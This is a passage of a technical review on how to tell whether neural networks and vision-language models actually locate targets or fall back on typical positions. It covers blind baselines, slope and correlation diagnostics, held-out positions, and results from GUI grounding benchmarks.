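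Cole and colleagues also built a new dataset, iNatLoc500, from animal photographs that the public had uploaded to the nature website iNaturalist. The blob scored only 42.8 on it and CAM scored 60.2, a lead of 17 points, compared with 10 on ImageNet and 6 on CUB. Cole and colleagues conclude that iNatLoc500 is the harder test. We can't tell from the blob's score whether the animals in iNatLoc500 are further from the centre or just smaller, since either would lower it.

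### Placing an observer in a room

*LangLoc* (Panwar, Zendehdel Nobari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out where in a room someone is standing, and which way they are facing, from a description of what they can see. The system matches the described objects to objects in a 3D scan of the room and lays a grid of possible standing places over the floor, 25 centimetres apart. Each place scores points for the described objects that would be visible from it, with more points for nearer objects.

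One baseline ignores the description and always answers with the middle of the floor. Another is Qwen2.5-VL-2B, a small vision-language model that was not trained for the task and receives the description and a view of the room from above. The table gives the average distance in metres between the answer and the true position on 3RScan and ScanNet, two collections of indoor scans.

| Method | Full dataset, 1,300 scenes | 3RScan, 100 scenes | ScanNet, 100 scenes |
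|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the floor | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.28 |
| Vision-language model | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| LangLoc without dialogue | 1.53 | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| LangLoc with dialogue | not tested | 0.93 | 0.59 |

Without dialogue, the blind guess has the lowest error in every column. Panwar and colleagues explain that a description often fits several parts of a room, and that their system picks one of them, which can produce a larger error than guessing the middle. The system may still be learning something from the description. If people were equally likely to stand anywhere in a square room, a midpoint error of 1.37 metres would correspond to a room about 3.6 metres across. A random guess in that room would miss by 1.87 metres on average, compared with 1.53 metres for LangLoc.

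In the version with dialogue, the system asks yes-or-no questions about what is visible and how objects are arranged, choosing those that best separate the remaining candidates. It clearly beats the midpoint, but it also has more information. A human annotator answered the questions for 3RScan, and a vision-language model with access to the view's true labels answered them for ScanNet. In a pilot on ten scenes where people typed the descriptions and answers, the average error was 0.66 metres with dialogue and 0.91 metres for the midpoint. In these small rooms, a person working from the description alone missed by 0.70 metres, only about 20 centimetres less than the midpoint guess, which ignores the text.

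Panwar and colleagues object that the midpoint has no practical value. They argue that its low error is a side effect of small rooms, and that it gives neither a meaningful position within the room nor a direction of view. They are right that it gives no direction. On the full dataset, LangLoc's heading is off by 47 degrees on average and the vision-language model's by 85, compared with the 90 that random headings would give. They are also right that an answer that is the same for every description has no practical use.

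If guessing the midpoint gets the best average distance but has no practical value, then a good average distance in these rooms is weak evidence that a method is useful. A hit rate would show how often the midpoint is close to the observer. In the 3.6-metre room, it would be within half a metre only about 6 percent of the time.

Panwar and colleagues instead point to the closest of the system's ten highest-scoring places, which gives their headline median error of 0.95 metres. Comparing the best of ten answers with one midpoint favours the system. With a single answer, its median error is 1.31 metres, against 1.26 for the midpoint. On ScanNet, even the best of ten answers was barely more accurate on average, with an error of 1.25 metres against 1.28.

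LangLoc's score rewards a blind guess, but LangLoc is not an example of a network learning to make one, because it chooses positions with a fixed scoring rule that is never trained on where people stood. The vision-language model might be guessing the middle of the floor, since its headings are nearly random, but an average error of 1.54 metres could come from many kinds of wrong answer. Plotting its predicted positions would show whether they stay near the middle when the observer stands by a wall.

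## How can a test tell finding the target from guessing a typical position?

The usual test divides one collection of pictures at random into training and test sets. This gives a matched split, in which target positions follow the same distribution in both sets, so the test can't show whether a network is finding the target or guessing a typical position.

Under squared error, the best constant guess is the average target position in the n training pictures. A network that always predicts this position has an expected error of V(1 − 1/n) on those pictures and V(1 + 1/n) on new ones, where V is the variance of the target positions. With 1,000 training pictures, the two errors differ by 0.2 percent. Both errors fall together while training moves the output towards the average position, just as they do when a network is learning to find the target. A small gap between them therefore shows only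 that the network hasn't memorised individual pictures.

Rosenbaum, Besse and colleagues (2018), in *Learning models for visual 3D localization with implicit mapping*, describe a network that learned much more than a constant but still relied partly on typical positions. They recorded random walks in the computer game Minecraft. The network received 20 pictures from a walk, with their camera positions, and had to work out where the camera was for one more picture. Its results in new game worlds were similar to those in training, yet it put high probability near the 20 known positions, because the missing position was usually close to them. A second model predicted what the camera would see from each possible position and chose the position that best matched the picture. It had no information about where cameras tend to be, and it put much less probability near the known positions. Its answers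 had a slightly lower squared error (0.07 against 0.09), although the first network gave the true position a slightly higher probability. The training and test walks came from the same program, so the test scores alone could not have shown how much the first network relied on typical positions.

Researchers can compare a network with the best constant guess, withhold part of its input, plot its predictions against the true positions, measure its accuracy in each part of the picture, test it on positions absent from training, or move only the target. These tests are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

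### Comparing with the best constant guess

For squared error, a standard statistic makes this comparison:

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / V

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a predictor that always gives the average position of the test targets. *Remember to correct the bias when using deep learning for regression!* (2022) includes a baseline that always predicts the average forest cover in the training data. Its R² on the test data was −0.00003, just below zero because the training and test averages differ slightly.

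If a network does no better than the best constant prediction under its training loss, its score is no evidence that it uses its input. Any other score has to be compared with the best constant for that score, such as the median for absolute error.

Beating a constant prediction is weak evidence that a network can identify the target. In the hedging model, the network picks the right object with probability p and moves a fraction p of the way from the centre towards the object it picked, which gives an R² of p². A network that picks correctly 30 percent of the time scores 0.09. But a network that always predicts the midpoint between two mugs scores 0.5 without ever distinguishing them.

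### Withholding the image or the instruction

A blind baseline can also keep the picture and leave out only the words. Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, trained a system to choose which of the marked objects in a photograph a phrase described, then trained a copy without the phrases. The full system was correct 70.5 percent of the time, the copy 41.1 percent, and random choice 20.4 percent. When the copy could choose two objects, one of them was the target 73.1 percent of the time.

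This advantage may not come from position. The dataset's builders chose targets only from categories of object that appeared several times in the same picture. As a result, 43 of the 90 categories were the target less than 1 percent of the times they appeared, and a system could safely ignore, say, the only backpack in a picture. Cirik and colleagues consider this a possible explanation. Their simplest system without phrases, which scored 40.1 percent, received each object's position and size as well as its appearance. They did not test it on appearance alone, so we can't tell how much position contributed.

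Dong and colleagues ran a similar test on trained vision-language models by replacing each description with "the one". The table shows how often the box predicted by one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the target. Dong and colleagues built the Ref-Adv dataset, and the three RefCOCO datasets are older benchmarks.

| Dataset | Full description | "The one" |
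|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| RefCOCO+ | 88.9% | 39.4% |
| RefCOCOg | 89.9% | 38.3% |
| Ref-Adv | 58.3% | 21.4% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that regularities learned from similar training data would help a model less on Ref-Adv. The number of candidates probably explains part of the difference. Every picture in Ref-Adv has at least three objects of the target's category, so a random choice among them is right at most a third of the time, compared with half the time in a picture with a single distractor. To isolate a prior, researchers would have to compare each blind score with the score expected from random choice among the candidates in the same pictures.

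Repeating a test without the visual input helps to separate a prior from luck, because a model that relied on a fixed prior would tend to pass the same tasks in each attempt. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 percent on 522 tasks with the pictures and videos and 6.6 percent without them. Without them, the model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 every time.

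A finished model may do badly in a blind test even when the data contain regularities it could learn. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, tested a language model on only the text of two visual benchmarks. It scored about the same on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench (25.5) as on MMStar (24.2). They then trained it on four fifths of each benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every question. This raised the score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but by only 5.4 on MMStar.

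VSI-Bench is a set of spatial questions about videos, such as how large a room is. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions from the same templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Nearly all of the gain was therefore possible without the videos. The model with the videos may still have improved in a different way, by learning from them what the other model could only guess.

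Blind tests can also mislead when researchers remove the image only after training. A blank picture is unfamiliar, and networks often predict something close to the best constant guess on unfamiliar inputs. A network might therefore predict the middle of a blank picture and still find the mug in a real one. Training a separate network without images avoids this problem, but it only shows how well a network can score on the dataset without seeing the image, not whether the original network is guessing.

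### Plotting predictions against true positions

Instead of changing the input, researchers can look at how the predictions vary with the true positions. The hedging model predicts a particular pattern. Take one coordinate, measured from the centre of the scene, and let the targets have a standard deviation of s. The network picks an object at position o and predicts po. The object is the target with probability p and is otherwise unrelated to it, so the average product of prediction and true position is p × ps², or p²s². The standard deviation of the predictions is ps. It follows that

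slope = p²s² / s² = p²

correlation = p²s² / (ps × s) = p

The slope is the slope of a line fitted to predict the network's answer from the true position. If the network picks the right object half the time, the slope is 0.25, so when the mug is 40 centimetres to the right of the centre, the average prediction is only 10 centimetres to the right. The table compares this pattern with others. "Relative spread" is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by the standard deviation of the targets.

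| What the network does | Slope | Correlation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the centre | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Blends centre and object, right half the time | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Goes all the way to an object, right half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Exact in half the pictures, centre in the rest | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Always right, but soft-argmax drifts by 12% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

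The soft-argmax drift that Gu and colleagues analysed lowers the slope but keeps the points on a straight line, so the correlation stays high. In the earlier example with β = 5, the slope is less than 0.05, close to that of a constant guess, but the correlation is still 1 because the network has found the mug every time.

The slope equals the square of the correlation whenever a network predicts the conditional mean, whatever the source of its uncertainty. The pattern therefore shows that a network is hedging, but not that it confuses objects. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) reports the same flattening in a network that estimates properties of galaxies. The network overestimated the lowest values and underestimated the highest, especially for dust temperature. The paper attributes this to information missing from the input, which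 pulls the predictions towards the mean. A line fitted the other way, to predict the true value from the network's answer, had a slope of 1, as it does in the hedging model.

Noise in the input can also flatten the slope, as *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) explains for neural networks. Blurred pictures of a single mug could produce a low slope even though they contain nothing else that could be confused with the mug.

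The arrangement of the points can help to separate these causes. If the network blends with a fixed p, the points where it picked the right object make up a share p of the total and lie on a line of slope p, while the rest form a horizontal band. Blur would more likely produce a single tilted cloud. Another check is to plot pictures that contain only the target. If the slope rises to about 1, the other objects probably caused the flattening.

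Stretching the predictions until the slope is 1 also affects the two cases differently. It reduces the error for soft-argmax drift. For a network that blends and is right half the time, it multiplies every prediction by four and raises the average squared error from 0.75V to 3V. Similarly, *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) corrects a pull towards the mean in models, including ones that estimate people's ages from brain scans, and reports that the corrected models generally have a higher squared error.

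### Measuring accuracy in each part of the picture

An average score over all pictures gives little weight to unusual positions, because few targets are there. In *Zone Evaluation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) divided pictures into a central rectangle and four rings around it. They scored object detectors separately in each zone, counting only objects and predicted boxes whose centres were in that zone. The table gives the average precision of two detectors, DETR and GFocal, on COCO photographs.

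| Zone | Share of the picture | DETR | GFocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost ring | 36% | 29.8 | 31.1 |
| Second ring | 28% | 36.2 | 37.5 |
| Third ring | 20% | 39.8 | 39.4 |
| Innermost ring | 12% | 39.1 | 38.5 |
| Central rectangle | 4% | 45.7 | 43.8 |
| Whole picture | 100% | 40.1 | 40.1 |

DETR and GFocal have the same overall score, but the difference between centre and border is 15.9 points for DETR and 12.7 for GFocal. Both score higher on the whole picture than in any of the four rings, which together cover 96 percent of the area. In *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* (2023), Zheng, Chen and colleagues had already found that GFocal's score on another collection fell to 46.7, well below its overall value, when they left out only the central 1 percent of the picture. Large objects may be part of the reason, because their centres have to be near the middle.

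Size does not explain the whole difference. When Zheng and colleagues compared only objects of similar size, scores were still more than 10 points higher in the centre than near the border. Giving GFocal fewer positive training examples near the border widened the gap, and giving it fewer in the centre could reverse it.

A coordinate network's distance error can vary between zones even when the network identifies targets equally often in each. Suppose a network always predicts the exact position of some object in the unit square, and picks the right object half the time wherever the target is. Its average squared error is 0.5V for targets at the centre and 2V for targets in a corner, where V is the mean squared distance of an object from the centre, because a wrong object is usually further from a corner. Measuring the hit rate, the share of predictions within a set tolerance of the target,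 avoids this problem, because this network's hit rate is about 50 percent everywhere. A network that blends may pick the right object equally often, but it moves only halfway from the centre to that object. With a tolerance of 0.1, it reliably hits a correctly identified target only if the target is within 0.2 of the centre.

### Holding out positions

A shifted split deliberately puts the test targets in different positions from the training targets. Liu, Lehman and colleagues compared a shifted split with a random one in *An Intriguing Failing of Convolutional Neural Networks and the CoordConv Solution*. Their dataset has 3,136 examples, one for each possible centre of a small square on a canvas of 64 by 64 pixels. The random split uses 80 percent of the positions for training and the rest for testing. The shifted split, called the quadrant split, uses three quarters of the canvas for training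 and the remaining quarter for testing.

In the coordinate regression task, the network received a picture with a single white pixel at one of these positions and had to output the pixel's coordinates.

| Network | Random split | Held-out quadrant |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutions and fully connected layers, 85,000 weights | error under half a pixel | fails completely |
| Convolutions only, 12,000 weights | poor | error of about 5 pixels after tuning |
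| CoordConv, 900 weights | passes | passes |

The CoordConv network receives each pixel's coordinates as extra input, so it can learn one rule for reading coordinates and apply it anywhere on the canvas. The larger network's tiny error on the random split did not show that it had learned such a rule, because every test pixel had training pixels nearby.

This experiment tests whether a network can transfer to new positions, not whether it guesses the centre. There was only one white pixel, so the network did not have to distinguish the target from other objects. An error on the held-out quadrant does not imply a constant guess either. Always predicting the average training position would miss by about 28 pixels there, so the network with an error of 5 pixels was clearly using the picture. In the reverse task, a network received coordinates and had to highlight the right pixel. Liu and colleagues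 found that an ordinary convolutional network put most of its probability on the same two pixels for all the held-out positions, which is close to a constant answer, though not at the centre.

Camera pose regression, the task of estimating a camera's position and direction from a photograph of a known place, shows a similar failure in real scenes. In *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression*, Sattler, Zhou and colleagues trained two networks, PoseNet and MapNet, on pictures they took while riding up an escalator, then tested them on pictures from the parallel escalator going down. Both networks placed the test camera on or near the line of the upward ride. After training on pictures from a walk along some buildings, they again placed the test camera on or near the training path, although it was further from the buildings.

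These networks output a bias plus a weighted sum of learned vectors. If all the training positions lie on a line, the network can fit them with vectors that confine every possible answer to that line. MapNet learned mostly such vectors. PoseNet's vectors pointed in more directions, but it still placed the test pictures on the line, so it had failed to learn suitable weights for them. Active Search, which matches features of the picture to a 3D model of the scene, handled both cases well.

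The networks seemed to match each picture to a similar training picture and output a position close to where its camera had been. A constant guess is too weak a baseline to detect this, so Sattler and colleagues used image retrieval, which finds the most similar training picture and returns its camera position. None of the networks they compared beat retrieval consistently. In the largest outdoor scene, Street, the median error was 5.2 metres for retrieval, 20.3 metres for a version of PoseNet and 0.85 metres for Active Search.

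More training positions helped, but only to a limited extent. In a computer-generated version of a shop front, increasing the training set from 203 to 9,412 pictures reduced MapNet's median error from 1.07 to 0.33 metres. Retrieval that interpolated between several similar pictures reached 0.38 metres with the same 9,412 pictures, and Active Search reached 0.01 metres with the original 203.

In *Reassessing the Limitations of CNN Methods for Camera Pose Regression*, Ng, Lopez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) accept that these networks extrapolate badly, but attribute this to the positions and directions of the training cameras. In the Street scene, the training cameras pointed in only four main directions, 90 degrees apart. When Ng and colleagues trained a network on the test pictures themselves, the median error was 0.89 metres. This shows that the scene wasn't too complex for the network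 to fit, though not that the network can generalise.

Ng and colleagues then generated artificial views from new positions and directions around the training cameras. Training on these reduced the error in the Street scene to 3.85 metres, better than retrieval but still worse than Active Search. In another scene, training on 400 real pictures with one artificial view each gave an error of 0.11 metres, compared with 0.13 metres for 4,000 real pictures, so the variety of views mattered more than their number. However, their network first retrieves a similar training picture and then predicts the camera's offset from it, so these results do not show that better data would be enough for a network that predicts the position directly.

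A failure on held-out positions has at least two possible explanations. The network may rely on typical positions, or it may recognise the target but have never learned to output coordinates in that region. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping all positions in the training set and holding out only certain pairings of object and position. For example, the red mug would never be at the right end of the table in training, but other requested objects would be.

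### Moving only the target

Moving an object while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged tests whether its position affects a network's prediction. Zheng and colleagues used a version of this test to find out why detectors did worse near the border of an image. They cut 14,976 objects out of photographs, scaled them to a fixed size and placed them in a three-by-three grid on a black background. The detector GFocal did not do best in the central cell. Objects from the centre of the original photographs were easier to detect than the others in every cell.

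Zheng and colleagues conclude that the difference in appearance between central and border objects matters more than their position. Szabó and Horváth, however, found large drops when they moved objects to the border. Both results could be right, because Szabó and Horváth moved objects until they touched the border, whereas the centres of Zheng and colleagues' outer cells were 100 pixels from the nearest edge of a 600-pixel picture. The black background also removed the objects' usual surroundings.

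If a network has to find a requested object, the most informative change is to swap the target with a distractor. Suppose a red mug and a blue mug have the same size and shape, and the network is asked for the red one. Swapping them leaves mugs in the same two places, so a rule that depends only on where mugs are gives the same answer as before. The table shows how several rules respond to different changes.

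| Rule | Both mugs move together | Mugs swap places | Request changes to the blue mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed position | no change | no change | no change |
| One fixed position per request | no change | no change | changes |
| Midpoint of the two mugs | follows | no change | no change |
| Mug nearest the centre | usually follows | no change | no change |
| Requested mug | follows | follows | changes |

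Only the last rule responds to the swap. The size of the response also indicates how often the network picks the correct mug. If it picks the correct mug with probability p and the other mug otherwise, the swap moves its prediction by an average of 2p − 1 times the distance between them. If it picks at random, the movements cancel out over many pictures. If it is correct 75 percent of the time, the average movement is half the distance.

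Editing a photograph to move the target can introduce flaws such as missing shadows or visible seams, and a network may fail because of these rather than the move. To check for this, researchers can cut the object out and paste it back in its original place. Those who use a simulator or a real table can move the objects instead of editing images, as some robot benchmarks do. If a test swaps two mugs that have each often stood in both places during training, a failure to follow the swap can't be due to unfamiliar positions either.

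## Do current vision-language models fall back on typical positions?

Vision-language models mostly write positions as text, so a model without enough visual evidence could fall back on a familiar number as well as a familiar place. Researchers have looked for this mainly in screenshots, because a program that operates a computer has to turn an instruction such as "save the file" into a click at exact coordinates. A model that guesses because it can't find the button is using a fallback. There is much less evidence that models take positional shortcuts, which would mean clicking on the usual place even when the button is plainly visible elsewhere.

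### Coordinates as text

*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for programs that operate phones, uses a typical request in which the model receives a screenshot and a description of the next action and must return only x and y coordinates. Some models give these in pixels, while others treat every screenshot as 1,000 units wide and 1,000 high. If the program reads the coordinates on the wrong scale, the click misses even though the model found the target.

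Many models write each number one digit at a time. For 789, the model chooses a 7, then an 8, then a 9, and each choice depends on the picture, the instruction and the digits so far. If it starts with a 1, no later digit can make the number 789. As explained earlier, the usual training loss for text ignores how far a wrong number is from the right one. *BAMI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two wrong answers for a target at 789. The answer 189 has one wrong digit but is 600 units away, while 801 has three wrong digits and is 12 units away.

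When the picture gives little guidance about the next digit, the model's choice depends largely on which digits were common in its training data.

### Shuffling the position signals

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures*, tested what a model outputs when it can't tell where things are. They used two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, on ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of high-resolution screenshots from professional software. They randomly shuffled the image patches' position signals, so the model still received the screen's contents, but with the wrong locations.

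The model's answers under different shuffles bunched together, whereas random guesses would have been scattered over the screen. The average distance between two answers was about 0.16 of the screen's diagonal for both model sizes, compared with 0.40 (3 billion weights) and 0.44 (7 billion) under normal conditions.

The comparison with normal conditions is doubtful because the normal figures probably compare answers to different tasks. A table caption in the paper describes them as distances within one input, and the paper's formula measures the distance between two answers to the same task under different shuffles. But without shuffling, a model that always writes the most probable digit gives the same answer every time, so the distance should be zero. Random sampling of the digits would not plausibly produce 0.40 either. Du, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning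 for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, drew 64 answers per task from several models, including both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and the answers tended to overlap in a shared region.

The random baseline also needs correcting. Tao and colleagues give it as 0.5214, the average distance between two random points in the unit square, but they divide their measured distances by the diagonal without doing the same to the baseline. Dividing the baseline too gives 0.37, or 0.36 for the common 16:9 screen. The shuffled answers are still less than half as far apart as random points, but the normal answers are further apart, which makes sense if they belong to different targets and many of those are in menus and toolbars near the edges.

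So the answers do bunch together, but the gap between 0.16 and 0.40 does not measure the effect of shuffling. At one screen size, 1920 by 1080, the smaller model's shuffled answers were further apart than its normal ones (0.20 against 0.12). Bunching within a task doesn't show that the model returns to the same place in every task, since the instruction alone could lead it to one position for each task.

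Better evidence comes from an appendix that counts how often each number appeared as a coordinate across all tasks.

| Model and position signals | Three most common numbers (count) | Total for the ten most common |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, normal | 1024 (296), 105 (54), 10 (35) | 549 |
| 7 billion, shuffled | 1024 (902), 1234 (582), 567 (580) | 2,889 |
| 3 billion, normal | 1024 (397), 1056 (82), 356 (73) | 774 |
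| 3 billion, shuffled | 1024 (591), 1056 (426), 568 (184) | 2,192 |

ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 tasks, which gives 3,162 coordinates if each task has one answer. In that case, ten numbers account for 91 percent of the larger model's shuffled output and 17 percent of its normal output. If the shuffled counts cover three answers per task, the shuffled share falls to 30 percent, still clearly higher than 17 percent.

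These favourites look more like familiar numbers than typical button positions. The number 1024 is 40 percent of the way across a screen 2,560 pixels wide, but only 27 percent across one 3,840 pixels wide. If the model were relying on typical screen layouts, the number would change with the width. The nearly equal counts for 1234 and 567 suggest that the model often wrote them as a pair, much like a placeholder a person might type in an example. The model returns to a constant when its input is unfamiliar, as in the earlier experiments on the best constant guess, but this constant need not be the average or even the most common position of its training targets.

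The number 1024 is also the most common coordinate under normal conditions, making up 9 percent of the larger model's coordinates and 13 percent of the smaller one's. Targets are very unlikely to be at exactly that pixel so often. This supports the claim by Tao and colleagues that the fallback also occurs in ordinary use on large screens, at least for models that get fewer than one task in five right.

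### Subtracting the favourite digits

Tao and colleagues use the shuffled runs to correct the normal one. Whenever the model is about to write a digit, they compute a score for each candidate:

score = log(normal probability) − α × average log(shuffled probability)

The model outputs the digit with the highest score. The strength of the correction, α, is largest for the first digit of each coordinate, where a mistake matters most, and shrinks for later digits. Brackets and commas keep their normal probabilities.

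Suppose the normal run gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.40 and the digit 6 a probability of 0.35, while the shuffled runs give them 0.60 and 0.05. With α at 0.5, the score amounts to dividing the normal probability by the square root of the shuffled one. This gives 0.52 for the 1 and 1.57 for the 6, so the model writes 6. In one of the paper's examples, the correction changed the predicted horizontal coordinate from 1024 to 659, which matched the target's position.

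The method can promote a digit that neither run supports, because it divides by a probability that may be very small. A digit with a normal probability of 0.05 and a shuffled probability of 0.0005 would score 2.24, higher than both of the others. This may be why shrinking α matters so much. With a constant α, the larger model scored 18.2 percent, slightly worse than with no correction.

With the full method, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 11.6 to 13.3 percent for the smaller model and from 18.5 to 19.1 percent for the larger one. These gains amount to about 27 and 10 more correct clicks in 1,581 tasks, and the second is small enough to be chance. Either the models' bias towards certain coordinates causes few of the misses, or the correction removes only a few of those it causes.

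### Searching for something that isn't there

Models can also make much more sensible guesses. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 to point to every place they would examine when searching a photograph for an object. The object was absent from about 2,400 of the photographs. Zhang compared the models' points with where people looked when searching for the same object, and with where people looked when viewing the photograph freely.

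On the photographs without the object, Qwen's search points correlated at 0.45 with the gaze of people who were searching and at 0.19 with the gaze of free viewers. Gemma's correlations were 0.40 and 0.22. When Qwen had to look for a bottle that wasn't there, its written reasoning listed places such as near the table and behind the dishes.

These models therefore have a positional prior that depends on the request and probably on the scene. A prior for each word, such as "bottles are usually halfway down the picture", could produce part of the correlation. Comparing each map with maps for the same word in other photographs would show how much. Asking for all plausible places also encourages this kind of answer, whereas asking for a single click on a screenshot does not. Still, a test that checks only for one repeated point would miss this kind of fallback.

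### Paired instructions on one screen

*GUI-Primitives*, published in August 2026, tests whether models follow the words of an instruction when the picture stays the same. It has 497 pairs of instructions. The two instructions in each pair refer to the same screenshot and landmark but have different targets, such as the button to the left of the landmark and the button to its right. A model that always clicks the same place can get at most one of the two right.

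The best of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, put 31 percent of its clicks inside the target, and GPT-5 put 27 percent. People chose correctly between the two candidate boxes 97 percent of the time, though choosing between marked boxes is an easier task. The researchers queried the commercial models in May 2026, and these figures may not hold for the stronger models that have appeared since.

Some models did repeat positions. Llama 3.2, which answered with the top left corner on nearly half of the items, did the same on a quarter of ScreenSpot-Pro. These answers were correctly formatted clicks at (0, 0), so they were not parsing errors. Few useful buttons are in the extreme corner, so this looks more like a way of giving no answer than a learned prior about buttons. Other models clicked almost the same place for both instructions in a pair. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did this in 37 percent of its failed pairs,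 and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 did it in about a quarter of theirs.

Another test changed the picture shown to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy was 22.0 percent with the right screenshot, 6.5 percent with a blank one, and 14.8 percent with a screenshot from another item about the same relation. The model kept two thirds of its accuracy with the wrong screenshot, but this does not necessarily mean it relied heavily on a typical layout. About 70 percent of the items use artificial screens from one generator, which always puts a toolbar at the top, a sidebar on the left and tiles in the middle, and often reuses the same landmark positions. The landmark may have been in nearly the same place in the wrong screenshot, where the model could find it by looking.

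### Why is the left side easier?

Fifteen of the 19 models were more accurate when the instruction asked for the element on the left than for the one on the right. The average difference across all 19 was 17 percentage points. *GUI-Primitives* hypothesises that Western interfaces place many frequently used controls on the left and that models have learned this pattern. The published rates imply the following click totals across the 19 models.

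| Instruction | On the left candidate | On the right candidate | Elsewhere or unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To the left of" | 314 | 9 | 1,026 |
| "To the right of" | 34 | 86 | 1,229 |

The models clicked on the left-hand candidate only 34 times when the instruction asked for the right-hand one, compared with 314 times when the left-hand one was correct. If they had used a prior for the left side to choose between the candidates, they would have made this error often. They clicked on the right-hand candidate 9 times when it was wrong and 86 times when it was correct, which is almost the same ratio, so the instruction influenced the choice about equally on both sides. Across both instructions, however, the models hit left-hand candidates 348 times and right-hand ones only 95 times.

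A prior could still be responsible if it draws clicks to the left whenever a model is unsure of the exact location, but scale errors could have a similar effect. Companies often shrink a large screenshot before their model processes it, and the model then answers in the coordinates of the smaller picture. The researchers corrected for this, which lowered the share of failed pairs in which GPT-5 appeared to give nearly identical clicks from 41 percent to 24 percent. If a scale error of 5 percent remained, a click meant for a point 300 pixels from the left edge would be off by 15 pixels, and one meant for a point 1,500 pixels from the edge would be off by 75. A click aimed at the centre of a button 32 pixels wide misses if it is off by more than 16 pixels horizontally. The same scale error should also make upper elements easier than lower ones, but the models did slightly better on lower ones,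 by a margin that could be chance.

The benchmark's layout may also contribute. Its targets are on average 29 percent of the way across the screen, so there is usually more room, and probably more elements, to the right of a landmark than to its left. An instruction with "right" would then leave more candidates to search than one with "left".

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite asymmetry on web pages, where three related models did better with "right" than with "left". This makes a general prior for the left less likely, since a prior learned from ordinary interfaces should also appear on web pages. Mirroring the artificial screens of *GUI-Primitives* would test this directly, because a learned prior would still favour the left, while an effect of the layout would switch sides.

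The larger problem in *GUI-Primitives* is that most clicks miss both candidates, which happened on 60 to 92 percent of items, depending on the relation. On a subset that people had checked, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the right candidate in 60 of the 62 cases where it hit either one. But for two relations, whether an element was inside a panel and whether it was partly covered, models that hit a candidate chose the right one only about 55 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. When the researchers drew numbered marks on the two candidates and asked for a number instead of coordinates, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30 to 87 percent. Marking also reduces the search to two elements, so the gain does not show how much of the problem lies in writing coordinates.

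### A single square in plain view

In *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Zheng and colleagues asked UI-TARS 1.5, a model trained to operate computers, to click on about the easiest target possible, a single coloured square on a plain grey background. The square filled exactly one patch of a 17 by 17 grid, and the 1,445 pictures covered every position in five colours.

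The model hit the square in 413 pictures, or 29 percent, so it failed in 71 percent, although the paper's summary gives a failure rate of about half. In 837 pictures, or 58 percent, it clicked on the patch directly below the square, and in 76 it clicked two patches below. A pull towards the centre can't explain the low clicks, because it would move clicks down only for squares above the middle row. Such squares appear in 47 percent of the pictures, but the clicks were too low in at least 63 percent.

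Neo and colleagues then trained linear formulas to read the square's position from the model's internal features. Around the fourteenth layer, these were accurate to within 10 pixels, close enough to hit a patch 28 pixels wide. The probabilities of the digits rose sharply only in the last two layers, and they became just as high for wrong digits as for right ones. To find where the coordinates take shape, they copied internal activity from one picture into the processing of another with the square in a different place. In layers 21 to 25, the answer changed most when they copied the activity at the marker that opens the coordinates.

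So the model represented the right position partway through its layers but lost it before writing the answer. Decoding the position makes it unlikely that the model failed to detect the square, though it does not prove that later layers use the position.

Neo and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the clickable part in real interfaces often lies a little below the most noticeable feature, and that the model learned to aim lower. If they are right, the model uses a shortcut even when the evidence is clear, but it has learned an offset from a visible object rather than a typical place on the screen. A mismatch between the model's coordinate scale and the picture's could also explain the low clicks, although it would normally shift them sideways as well. Plotting the error for each row would help distinguish the two explanations, because a scale error grows with distance from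 the top and a learned offset need not.

### Moving the buttons on real pages

*GUI-Perturbed* comes closest to testing for a positional shortcut on realistic screens. Wang and colleagues took 390 tasks on saved web pages and changed each page in several ways, keeping the requested element. One version shuffled the buttons and changed their style, and another shrank the page to 70 percent of its size. Some instructions named the target directly, and others described it by its position relative to another element. They tested three closely related models with about 7 billion weights each, two of which started from Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each change.

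| Model | Shuffled and restyled, named | Shuffled and restyled, described | Page at 70%, named | Page at 70%, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2.8 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 5.4 |

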